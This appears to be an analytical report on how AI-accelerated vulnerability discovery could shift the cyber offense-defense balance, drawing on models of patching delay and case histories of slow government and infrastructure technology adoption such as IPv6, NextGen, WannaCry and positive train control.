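The matrix M records how easily an intruder can pass between each pair of systems, and its largest eigenvalue, ρ(M), measures how readily the network as a whole spreads an attack. The parameter κ scales the speed of spread, and δ is the rate at which staff contain compromised systems. Unfixed flaws raise ρ(M) by making systems easier to enter, so a growing backlog of them can push a network over the threshold even if nobody adds a connection.

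Faghani simulated 260 linked systems with AI finding flaws at eight times the normal rate. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the links between systems by 60% left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. Faster repair therefore left less risk than isolation in these simulations, although the paper's abstract suggests that isolating systems can work better. The scores depend on assumed values, including how much each unfixed flaw helps an intruder, so a real hospital can't use them to decide which to buy first.

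### When both sides invest more

AI makes attackers and defenders more capable at the same time. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders, a pattern the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their example from computer security concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's, measured by how many flaws each would expect to find, the expected number of zero-days is:

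S = min(A, N) × (N − min(D, N)) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender has missed. In a system with ten flaws, where the two sides always make equal efforts, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days if each side finds one flaw, because they have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5. If each finds nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero because the defender has found everything.

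A wall along half of a border also does little good if the enemy can walk round it, but doubling the spending could extend it along the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done better in the Second World War if both sides had spent twice as much beforehand, since cost was one reason its Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border. Greater spending helps the defender in this way only if it can win at any point it fully covers and can eventually cover every point. They doubt that a warship could meet both conditions against missiles, because its interceptors would interfere with one another.

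This result is one of the best arguments for giving defenders AI that finds flaws, but it depends on the assumption that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. If both sides search equally hard for ten flaws and the defender fixes only 60% of those it finds, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws peaks at just over four. It falls only to four once both sides have found everything, so the later stage that favours defenders almost disappears.

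Defenders also need the supply of flaws to run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model leaves out new flaws, but they say defence clearly wins in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Lohn and Jackson are less confident that defenders can find most flaws. Simple automated testing, which feeds a program random inputs, soon stops finding new ones, so running it faster before release is useful. Groups of human experts keep finding flaws for years. If AI resembles the experts, it may keep finding flaws for both attackers and defenders without exhausting them. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, also leaves open how many flaws there are and whether AI will find the obscure ones.

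If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days. The overlap helps the defender only if the defender fixes the shared flaws first.

### If both sides speed up equally

One objection is that equal acceleration should change nothing, because if attackers and defenders both work ten times faster, whoever was ahead is still ahead. Some historical evidence supports this. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that the balance has stayed fairly stable through large changes in technology, and that AI probably won't change it.

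The objection is correct if every step speeds up by the same factor. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a fourfold increase in all rates, including the arrival of new flaws, and finds that the pattern of backlogs stays the same. Successful attacks still rise fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, which would leave a hospital that needs three weeks to recover from each attack worse off.

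Speeding up attack and defence equally can favour the attacker if some of the defender's steps stay slow. Suppose an attack takes 40 days to prepare, and a defence takes 20 days of technical work plus ten days for managers to approve it and find a time to switch the machines off. The defender finishes ten days early. If AI makes all the technical work ten times faster, the attack takes four days and the defence takes two plus the same ten, so the defender finishes eight days late. In this example, any speed-up of more than two times lets the attacker finish first.

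Lohn and Jackson get a similar result from their patching data. They estimate that if AI could instantly write both patches and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without such AI, because people would still install the patches slowly. The estimate is for flaws where defenders have no head start.

Cosandal and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which attackers gather around a flaw until someone patches it. At first, each flaw suffers an average of 34 exploits. When the researchers double the rate at which attackers arrive and the rates at which defenders find and patch flaws, the average becomes infinite. Attackers now multiply faster than defenders discover the flaws, so the few flaws that stay hidden longest attract enormous numbers of them. The real average could not be infinite, because the world has a limited number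 of attackers, and it is finite in a second version of the model where attackers lose interest. The result also depends on leaving unchanged how often new flaws appear and how quickly each attacker finishes and leaves. If those two rates also doubled, the average would stay at 34.

The argument for pessimism therefore depends on defenders having more of the slow steps. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives a reason to expect this: using an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* names hospitals and public utilities as places where installing patches is already difficult because it disrupts their work. But attackers have slow steps too, and defenders can shorten some of theirs. Lohn and Jackson observe that administrators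 delay patching partly because a faulty patch can do as much harm as an attack, so AI that tests patches reliably could give them the confidence to patch sooner.

F is the part of the defender's delay that AI cannot shorten. If AI reduces everything else on both sides almost to nothing, the condition D < H + A becomes F < H. In the example above, a head start of just over ten days would then be enough. A water company that can stop its pumps only once a year might need a head start of up to a year, even with a perfect tool for finding and fixing flaws.

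## How quickly have governments taken up new technology?

The US federal government is a good place to measure delays in adopting technology because its auditors record them. Typically, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, tells agencies to adopt a technology by a certain date. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, or a department's own inspector general later checks what they did.

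The table compares four federal programmes with one from the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

| Programme | Began | Deadline | Position at the deadline | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal move to IPv6 internet addresses | 2005 | September 2025, for 80% of devices | No agency had announced reaching it | Unfinished after 20 years |
| Smart cards for federal staff | 2004 | October 2007 and October 2008 | None of eight agencies met the 2007 date | Limited use for computer login after 7 years |
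| Replacement of the core tax file | 2009 | 2014, for one key stage | Stage postponed to 2023 | Unfinished after 17 years |
| NextGen air traffic control | 2003 | 2025 | About 16% of expected benefits by the end of 2024 | Some parts due after 2030, at least 27 years on |
| NHS electronic care records | 2002 | 2010 | Many hospitals still without them | About 90% of NHS trusts had a system after 21 years |

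The table shows how long difficult changes can take, not how long government technology projects take on average. Auditors write more about big programmes in trouble than about small projects that go well, and the NHS programme is included partly because its failure is famous. All five programmes were also unusually hard, since they had to change either every agency at once or a system that millions of people used daily. Patching software is a much smaller job, and federal deadlines allow weeks to patch flaws that attackers are already using.

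### Orders to every agency

Every device on the internet has a numerical address. The older addressing system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the supply has run out. The newer system, IPv6, allows vastly more. Many networks run both systems during the changeover, so their defenders have to configure and watch two sets of rules.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the first federal deadlines for adopting IPv6 in 2005. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Internet Protocol Version 6*, almost all of the 24 major agencies had put an official in charge by April 2006, but ten had no IPv6 policies or means of enforcing them. The Defense Department's earlier attempts had failed or been abandoned by the time GAO reviewed its latest one in 2020. That November, OMB ordered agencies to have at least 80% of their networked devices using only IPv6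 by the end of September 2025.

In *If Not Now, When?*, an opinion piece in HSToday, a former technology co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force writes that, by October 2025, no agency had publicly announced reaching 80%. The former co-chair infers that most had fallen well short, because an agency that had succeeded would probably have said so. The evidence is indirect, but it is hard to think of a better explanation for the silence.

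The technology worked. More than three quarters of India's internet users had IPv6 by then, although that is an easier target than giving up IPv4. Federal agencies had difficulty because equipment sold as ready for IPv6 often came with security and monitoring tools that still depended on IPv4, and few engineers knew IPv6. Agencies put off the change because they lacked expertise, and the delay kept them from gaining it. This is very close to the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described in firms.

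Officials also had good personal reasons to wait. A manager who switches off one of the two systems is responsible for any outage that follows, while the risk of running both is familiar and spread across the whole government. OMB also set no serious penalty for missing the deadline.

The smart-card programme began with a presidential directive in August 2004. A card with a chip makes logging in safer because a thief needs the card as well as the password. The government's standards institute, NIST, published the technical standard within six months. OMB then told agencies to issue cards to staff with 15 or fewer years of service by 27 October 2007, and to everyone else a year later. It also told agencies to require staff to use the cards.

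When GAO checked eight agencies in 2008, none had met the first deadline. Most were not using the chips in the few cards they had issued, and a card whose chip isn't connected to the login system works only as a photo badge. GAO traced this partly to OMB, which had pressed agencies to issue cards more than to use them. Three years later, GAO's *Personal ID Verification* (2011) found that the same eight agencies had made substantial progress in issuing cards, but limited progress in using them to log in and almost none in accepting one another's cards. This is the assimilation gap that Fichman and Kemerer found in firms, made worse here by a target based on cards issued rather than cards used.

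The obstacles were mostly mundane. Staff in remote places had to travel to collect a card, and agencies had no procedure for people who turned up without one. Some agencies lost track of which contractors still had cards after their contracts ended. Officials said money was short, but GAO gave at least as much weight to managers who had not made the work a priority. Use of the cards for login did not rise sharply until 2015, after hackers stole records on more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office and the White House demanded quick action.

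### Systems that have to keep running

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in a system called the Individual Master File. The system is more than 60 years old and is written partly in assembly language, which gives instructions to a machine almost one step at a time. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, the IRS abandoned one replacement project in 2009 and began the present one the same year.

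GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) reports that by September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion on the replacement and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028. It had changed its plans several times, and one key stage had slipped nine years. In 2022, Congress gave the agency about $4.8 billion for modernisation in general, and in fiscal year 2024 the IRS spent $512 million less than planned on 23 modernisation programmes. Most projects were on schedule that year, but an agency that keeps revising its schedule can meet it every year and still finish years late.

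Better programming tools may speed up adoption less than one would expect, as a delay at the IRS shows. The IRS planned to switch to new core software in January 2025, after running the old and new versions side by side. Government Executive (2024) reports that defects in the code and data put the planned start of this parallel running at risk. It began in April 2024, while staff were still fixing the defects. The IRS postponed the switch partly because the planned test would have missed the peak of a tax filing season. AI might find and fix such defects in days, but the filing peak comes only once a year, so a team that misses it has to wait or take a risk with everyone's refunds.

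In March 2025 the IRS paused all 23 programmes to rethink its priorities. Work on the core file has since continued. The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan* for fiscal year 2027 describes new software that has handled some regular jobs since mid-2025, and engineers have used AI tools to improve code they had converted from the old language. Other parts have not yet been converted, and work on the runs that finalise accounts has not begun. The plan notes that new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages, and that many of the employees who know them can retire. Delay makes the job harder because the IRS needs people who understand the old system to replace it.

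The modernisation of US air traffic control had a longer timetable but still missed it. In 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched NextGen, which was to replace radar with satellite tracking and much spoken radio traffic with digital messages by 2025. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has issued 50 audit reports on the programme. Its *Observations and Lessons Learned From OIG Reviews* (2025) found that the FAA had achieved about 16% of the total expected benefits by December 2024. By then the FAA had invested more than $15 billion of the estimated $36 billion that it and the airlines were to spend in total. Some capabilities will not be in place until after 2030.

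The 16% measures benefits, such as fewer delays, and equipment that the FAA installed in 2024 had had little time to produce any. The FAA's *NextGen Final Report* (2025) lists many systems that work. By 2015 all 20 centres that handle high-altitude traffic had replaced a system from the 1960s with new software, and by 2025 all 20 could send text messages to cockpits. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* records that the FAA beat its deadline for a similar service at airport towers. The high-altitude centres were due to have the messaging service by September 2021, but eight of the 20 still lacked it in August 2023. The FAA blamed the pandemic for much of the delay.

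Auditors had been describing the shortfall since 2006, so Covid cannot explain it. In an earlier study, the DOT Office of Inspector General attributed the disappointing benefits to implementation problems and optimistic assumptions. FLYING's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* adds that the FAA cancelled a new voice communications system for controllers, which delayed that upgrade by a decade or more. Some of the benefits also depended on airlines, because a digital message is useful only if the airline has bought equipment to receive it. An AI defence that depends on several organisations sharing information would have the same problem.

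England's National Programme for IT, launched in 2002, was meant to give every NHS patient an electronic care record by 2010. Auditors later put its expected cost at about £11.4 billion. Ministers signed large regional contracts centrally, but hospitals worked in different ways and wanted different things from the software. Two of the main suppliers left. The government announced in 2011 that it would dismantle the programme, and it took until late 2023 for about nine in ten NHS trusts to have an electronic record system of some kind.

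Another part of the same programme went well. By the end of 2007, hospitals across England could store and share X-rays digitally. Digital images made radiologists' work more convenient without changing it much, whereas electronic care records change how nearly everyone in a hospital records their work. Horowitz's theory of military innovation predicts roughly this difference.

### A migration still under way

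The next large test of this kind is replacing current encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods used to protect most internet traffic and to verify that software updates are genuine. In August 2024 NIST published the first three finished standards for methods that should resist such a machine. President Biden had already set a goal, in May 2022, of moving federal systems to such methods, as far as feasible, by 2035. The White House later estimated the cost for civilian agencies at about $7.1 billion over ten years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also chose 2035 as the final year, with the most important systems to move by 2031.

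The plan allows 13 years from order to completion, more than the smart-card plan allowed but less than NextGen's. It starts with an inventory because agencies often don't know where they use encryption, which is built into web servers, door locks, satellites and products whose suppliers may no longer exist. The smart-card programme suggests measuring progress by the number of systems that no longer accept the old methods, because an agency could complete its inventory and buy only compliant products without protecting much.

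For secrets, the real deadline comes before anyone builds the machine, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expresses this as a simple condition. Data is at risk if:

X + Y > Z

X is how long the data must stay secret, Y is how long the migration takes, and Z is the time until a computer can break the old encryption. Suppose an agency finishes on time in 2035 and its personnel files must stay secret for ten years. A file sent just before the change is safe only if no such computer exists before 2045. If the agency finishes nine years late, as the IRS did with one stage of its core file, that date becomes 2054.

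AI can also shorten Z by finding a mathematical weakness that an ordinary computer can exploit. If the weakness is in the old encryption methods, agencies will have less time than the 2035 goal assumes, and they may not be able to migrate any faster. If it is in a replacement, agencies that have already migrated will have to do so again. This is a good reason to design systems so that engineers can change the encryption method without rebuilding everything around it.

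### AI in federal agencies

Federal agencies have been taking up AI faster than they took up IPv6, at least going by the uses they report. They have had to list these uses since 2020. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the lists for 2023 to 2025, along with federal job advertisements, OMB memoranda, public submissions on regulation, and interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023.

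Agencies compile these inventories themselves, and inconsistently. Some offices listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI while others did not. An entry can be anything from one office's transcription software to a system that helps decide who gets benefits. OMB clarified its instructions in 2024 and 2025, which probably accounts for some of the growth. The Defense Department, by far the largest federal buyer of AI, is exempt from reporting.

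In March 2026, GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory listed no benefit to the agency. The inventory also left out several AI tools that officials said contractors were providing to help build criminal cases. The totals may therefore be too high in some places and too low in others.

Among uses for which agencies reported the stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because many of the projects were probably too new to be finished. If the number of entries grew by 69% in a year, at least 41% of the 2025 entries were new to the inventory. A better measure will be how many of the same projects are in routine use a year or two later. That is hard to find out because projects are labelled inconsistently, with no permanent number for each one in the consolidated lists for 2023 and 2024.

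Large agencies, those with more than 15,000 employees, accounted for 76% of all entries. They reported an average of 211 each, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones. Much of this difference is due to size. Large agencies averaged at most 14 uses per thousand employees, and probably far fewer because several have far more than 15,000 employees. Small agencies, which have fewer than 1,000 employees, averaged more than five per thousand. Relative to their size, the small agencies that reported may not be behind. But only 11 reported, and even an agency with five AI tools needs someone who understands them.

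AI specialists are scarce in the US federal government. Brookings found more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016, of which just under 3% mentioned AI skills. The share rose to about 8% in 2024, during a recruitment drive under Biden. The numbers then fell, and from the start of 2025 agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Advertisements are an imperfect measure of expertise, since existing staff can learn AI skills and some recent postings didn't mention AI even though the job was to promote it. In the workforce cuts of early 2025, recent recruits were the easiest to dismiss because many were still on probation, so agencies may have lost some of the AI specialists they had just hired.

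Agencies often rely on contractors to get projects into full use. Contractors had a part in 72% of projects in full use, while in-house and contracted development were about equally common among projects not yet in use. Brookings suggests that newer projects may draw on growing skills inside government, or that agencies may be able to build a prototype but not turn it into a working service. If the second explanation is right, giving more agencies access to a frontier model would produce more prototypes but not many more defences.

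Rules written for slower-changing technology delay the adoption of AI defences. The federal budget process begins about 18 months before the fiscal year it pays for. An agency that learns of a new AI defence just before the process begins therefore waits about 18 months for new money, and one that just misses the start waits up to 30. Even the shorter wait is twice the nine-month head start in the earlier hospital example. Asking the public for feedback on a tool can require an approval that takes another six to nine months. Security approvals cover a product as it was when assessed, and major changes usually trigger a reassessment. This suits software that changes every few years better than AI models that change every few months.

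Agencies can get around some of these obstacles by moving money they already have or by using free tools, which may need no new budget. The government's Technology Modernization Fund has also paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies outside the normal budget cycle, though its application process is demanding and its authority to spend recently lapsed for two months. Several technologists who had taken pilots to full use told Brookings that it mattered to have a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment.

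### The adoption gap

Vaintrob (2025) argued in *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that the US government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that this could leave it unable to deal with serious dangers from AI. She cited figures showing that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI. Public-sector professionals also reported using AI less than most Americans. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the government as a whole.

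Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because the old obstacles, such as poor data, low salaries for technical staff and little reward for taking risks, will not go away by themselves. Meanwhile, companies that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next version. She adds that if AI improves at an accelerating rate, even a constant delay in adopting it leads to a growing difference in ability.

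Whether that last point matters depends on what we measure. Suppose AI ability doubles every year and the government is always two years behind. When companies have tools with an ability of 4, the government's have 1. Two years later, the companies' tools have 16 and the government's have 4. The difference has grown from 3 to 12, but the companies' tools are still four times as able. For defence, a government needs tools good enough to stop a particular attack, which neither the difference nor the ratio quite measures. An agency two years behind the frontier might have such tools if the attackers are three years behind.

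She gives three reasons to start early. An agency that uses AI could cope better with a flood of new problems, for instance by continuously testing important networks for vulnerabilities. Elected governments would keep some ability to oversee companies and other groups that AI has made more powerful. Gradual adoption now would also make a panicked rush later less likely and give agencies time to train staff and test systems before relying on them.

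Brookings reports clear growth in federal use since her essay, but this does not show whether she was right, because private use has also grown and the inventories do not compare the two. The evidence on staff tends to support her view.

Vaintrob's recommendations include buying products more quickly once one agency has vetted them, paying technical staff better and organising data. These measures would make adoption faster and safer. She also wants plans for two cases in which the measures fail.

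One possibility is that state capacity collapses, and the government becomes largely ineffective because it never adopts AI on the necessary scale. Others would then need to do part of its work. She suggests independent organisations that can audit AI systems, institutions in other countries such as Britain and the Netherlands, and direct agreements with AI companies. She also mentions technical work that does not rely on policy, including promoting defensive technologies. That fallback only helps with defences that people can use without a functioning government. Phones would still get automatic updates, but a national programme to secure water companies probably would not happen.

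Her other case is a late, rushed adoption after a disaster or a sudden change in political priorities. For this she proposes teams of AI experts who have agreed in advance to join the government temporarily, tools that agencies could deploy at short notice, and tested instructions for deploying them. Some of this would be cheap, and it would also help an agency that was not in a crisis but had only a few months' head start. The temporary experts would still need someone inside the agency who knows how its systems fit together, for the reasons Cohen and Levinthal gave about consultants.

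### The dangers of hurrying

Vaintrob argues that governments should not adopt everything sooner, even if slowness is dangerous. Officials in a hurry may give an AI system more authority than anyone has tested it for, or become so dependent on one supplier that they can no longer regulate it. Whoever controls the system could influence decisions or reach sensitive data. Rapid adoption by one government might also alarm others into a race. She concedes that even steady adoption could go wrong if officials get used to the risks and want more automation than they can safely handle.

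This applies especially to security tools. An AI system that repairs flaws across a department needs permission to change the department's computers. A mistake could therefore stop all of them, and an intruder who took over the system would have the same permissions.

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the information that OMB requires about testing, monitoring and other safeguards. The systems may have been tested anyway, but outsiders can't tell whether an agency moved quickly because it was competent or because it skipped steps. Brookings also points to automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious hardship, and in the Dutch case helped bring down a government.

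Air traffic control again provides the example with the clearest dates, although it does not involve AI. In April and May 2025, the controllers who manage the airspace around Newark, near New York, lost their main and backup communications. The government soon announced a Brand New Air Traffic Control System, to be built largely by 2028, a remarkably short timetable after two decades of NextGen. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress that the plan needed $31.5 billion, of which the FAA had received $12.5 billion.

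Ryan (2026), in *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*, wrote that by August 2026 officials were reportedly considering reducing the role of Peraton, the company they had hired eight months earlier on a $1.5 billion contract to integrate the parts of the air traffic control overhaul. In September, the GAO found in *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) that the FAA had no reliable cost estimate and no integrated schedule. Then a technology failure forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Terpstra (2026), in *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control*, reported that the FAA had been warned in the preceding months that it was moving too fast and without enough coordination.

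The order of events does not prove that haste caused the failure, and the Newark outages had already shown that keeping old equipment is also dangerous. But a hurried programme especially needs an integrated schedule, so that each team can see which other systems its work could break.

Vaintrob argues that agencies drop burdensome rules in a crisis, so it is better to have a few important checks that are easy to follow, and to automate them where possible. For an AI tool that installs patches, these might be a trial on a small group of computers and a quick way to undo the change. Both add a little time to every patch, but an agency that trusts them may be willing to let the tool install patches without a committee meeting for each one.

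## How quickly have infrastructure operators taken up defences?

Hospitals, railways, and water and power companies share many of a tax office's difficulties, including tight budgets and old software. They also depend on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, trains and power stations. A bad update to one of these computers can cut off a town's water or stop a train, so operators often have good reason to install updates slowly.

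### Why the machines are hard to update

Operational technology typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, according to NIST. Suppliers often stop supporting the software well before the equipment wears out, and a hospital is unlikely to scrap a working scanner for that reason.

Many machines also can't stop whenever a patch comes out. American nuclear reactors, for instance, usually shut down for refuelling only every 18 to 24 months.

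Even when the machine is idle, the operator may have to wait for its manufacturer to test and approve the patch. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in 2014 in a widely used encryption library. The fix was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers could install it quickly, but owners of industrial control systems had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its software with the new library. This took weeks, and never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

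These delays add up. Suppose a power station stops for maintenance once a year and the maker of its control system takes 60 days to approve each patch. If a patch comes out at a random time, the next stoppage after its approval is six months away on average. The total delay averages about eight months and can reach 14.

Mandatory standards for the North American high-voltage grid allow delays in patching. Companies must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install them or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. A plan is sensible if installing the patch would cause a blackout, but it also lets a company run unpatched machines for a long time while complying fully.

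Operators can instead cut an unpatched machine off from the rest of the network. This can be much quicker than waiting for a patch, but staff then have to carry information by hand.

Operators also bear only part of the harm when their systems fail. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, in 2021, drivers across the South rushed to buy petrol. A small water company deciding on a $50,000 security upgrade has little financial reason to consider the losses of restaurants and clinics that would close without water.

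### WannaCry and a patch that already existed

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding a ransom, affecting more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of these trusts. The other 46 were disrupted because they had shut down or disconnected systems as a precaution, or because they shared systems with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices.

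Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England estimated that the health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and it identified at least 139 patients whose urgent referrals for possible cancer were cancelled. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

Microsoft had released a patch in March, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. The trusts had eight weeks between the first alert and the attack, which was the time available in the condition D < H + A. When the attack came, 34 trusts still had unprotected machines.

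Old equipment explains only part of this. About 5% of NHS computers and medical equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched. Some were MRI scanners that only the supplier could update, and NHS England and NHS Digital said this support was often poor. But most infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and trusts could have patched themselves. Trusts could also have protected unpatched machines by managing their firewalls properly.

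Nobody at the centre knew which trusts had acted on the alerts, because the Department of Health had no formal way of checking. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems it found. The department had told trusts in 2014 that they needed "robust plans" to stop using Windows XP by April 2015.

The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between the quality of a trust's leadership and whether it was infected. Inspectors had rated leadership inadequate at 12% of infected trusts and 7% of uninfected organisations, but the 12% was only four trusts. Size was a better predictor, since 23 of the 34 infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust. Some trusts said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain. Large trusts may have been more prone to infection even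 if they patched as quickly as small ones, because WannaCry spread between machines by itself and a larger network is more likely to contain at least one unpatched machine.

The attack ended early because a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking more devices. This is close to Varian's best shot case, in which one excellent defender protects everybody. Because the attack was cut short, probably more than 34 trusts had unpatched machines. Most of the infected trusts were in two NHS regions, and NHS England believes this was because WannaCry reached them before the researcher acted.

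The emergency also showed that the NHS could move faster. Over the weekend, NHS England worked with the companies that run GPs' computers, and by Sunday evening 3,486 practices, or 44%, had the necessary patches, although some may have had them already. One supplier can patch many practices at once, but a hospital with its own mixture of machines can't easily copy that approach.

### Automatic braking on American railways

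Positive train control brakes a train automatically if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a stop signal. US accident investigators first recommended something like it around 1970, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio Statement on Railroads Meeting Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2020). Congress made it compulsory on many main lines only in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and set a deadline of the end of 2015.

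In 2015, GAO's *Positive Train Control* reported on 29 railways. Twenty expected to finish implementing positive train control one to five years late, and three had no estimated date. Five expected to have the system working on their own tracks in time, and one was exempt because its trains ran slowly. Even those five might not have been able to use it fully, because they shared tracks with railways that were not ready.

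One of the main difficulties was that a locomotive has to work with the equipment on every railway it crosses. A large freight company had to decide with each of 260 other railways whether that railway's trains needed the system. A major component for the largest railways was still in development. Few suppliers made the equipment, and smaller railways struggled to get parts and support.

Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railways had complained about the speed and cost of adopting a technology they said was not fully developed, according to ENR's *US Railroads Finally Meet Positive Train Control Install Mandate*. Railways that met certain conditions could have until the end of 2020. GAO found that only four railways had finished by the end of 2018. A year later, only seven of the 31 railways whose systems had to work with other railways' systems had achieved this. GAO also reported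 that problems with software and suppliers had become more acute as the final deadline approached.

All the railroads met the extended deadline. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles of route, just over 12 years after the law was passed. In May 2015, before the original deadline, an Amtrak train had derailed in Philadelphia and killed eight people on a stretch where the system was not yet working.

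The railways had more reason for delay than the NHS trusts, because some of what they needed did not exist when Congress passed the law. But every railway covered by the mandate eventually complied, whereas not every trust acted on the NHS alerts. Closer supervision probably helped. Until 2015, the regulator's information was too vague to show each railway's progress. The regulator then began requiring monthly updates and planned how to penalise railways that fell behind.

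### Drinking water

The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, most of them small. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done both.

In May 2024, the EPA warned that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the Safe Drinking Water Act. Some had not changed default passwords, and some let all staff share one login or left former employees with access. The 70% may not apply to the whole country, because the EPA did not choose the systems at random. Many of the violations were for missing sections in a document, which do not necessarily mean that an attacker could get in.

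The EPA's inspector general looked for weaknesses visible from the internet at 1,062 water systems and reported in November 2024 that 97 of them, or about 9%, had critical or high-risk ones. The systems examined served an average of more than 180,000 people each, so the result is weak evidence about small towns. The count also excludes weaknesses visible only from inside the network.

In March 2023, the EPA tried to introduce regular cybersecurity checks by telling states to include them in sanitary surveys, the periodic inspections states already carried out of water systems' equipment and operation. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the order in court, and two associations of water suppliers joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new obligation without following the proper procedure, and that small suppliers would have to pay for it. A federal appeals court suspended the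 order in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

The following month, hackers whom the US government linked to Iran took over a controller that helped regulate water pressure at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation. Federal officials said the hackers had probably used a default password. The EPA's order might not have prevented this, since states usually survey a water system only about every three years. But changing a password requires no new technology, no approval from the manufacturer and hardly any money, so the special difficulties of operational technology can't easily explain why a default password would be left in place.

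Railways and water suppliers both objected to the cost of federal requirements. Congress gave the railways more time but kept the obligation, and they completed the required work. The checks on water suppliers ended, but suppliers still had to certify their own plans.

### How long patches take now

The best large source on patching is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combines scans of more than 13,000 organisations. It covers only vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has listed because attackers are known to be using them. These are the flaws organisations have most reason to fix quickly.

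| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws an organisation fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws it fixed on no machine | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to fix a flaw on every machine | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of listed flaws per organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Individual cases still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

The last row counts each flaw on each machine separately and draws on more than a billion records from the security company Qualys. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by Abbasi (2026), who works at Qualys, gives a median of only nine days from detection to repair. That appears to be the time for one machine, counting only the flaws that were repaired. The 43-day figure measures the time until an organisation has repaired its last affected machine, which is more useful because an intruder needs only one vulnerable machine.

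If patching followed the exponential curve, having 35% of cases open after 28 days would imply a half-life of about 18 days. This is much shorter than the 100 days that Lohn and Jackson used, as it should be for urgent flaws. But the curve fits badly at both ends. It predicts that 77% of cases would still be open after a week and about 3% after three months. In Verizon's data, 60–70% are open after a week, and the share eventually levels off at 9%, or some 47 million cases. This looks like the mixture of fast and slow defenders described earlier, with a group that may never finish patching.

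In 2025, organisations repaired 63.7 million cases before CISA had listed the flaw involved. That was 30% more than in 2024, so they had not simply become less diligent, but the total number of cases grew by 78%. Faghani's backlog equation predicts this pattern when cases arrive faster than organisations repair them.

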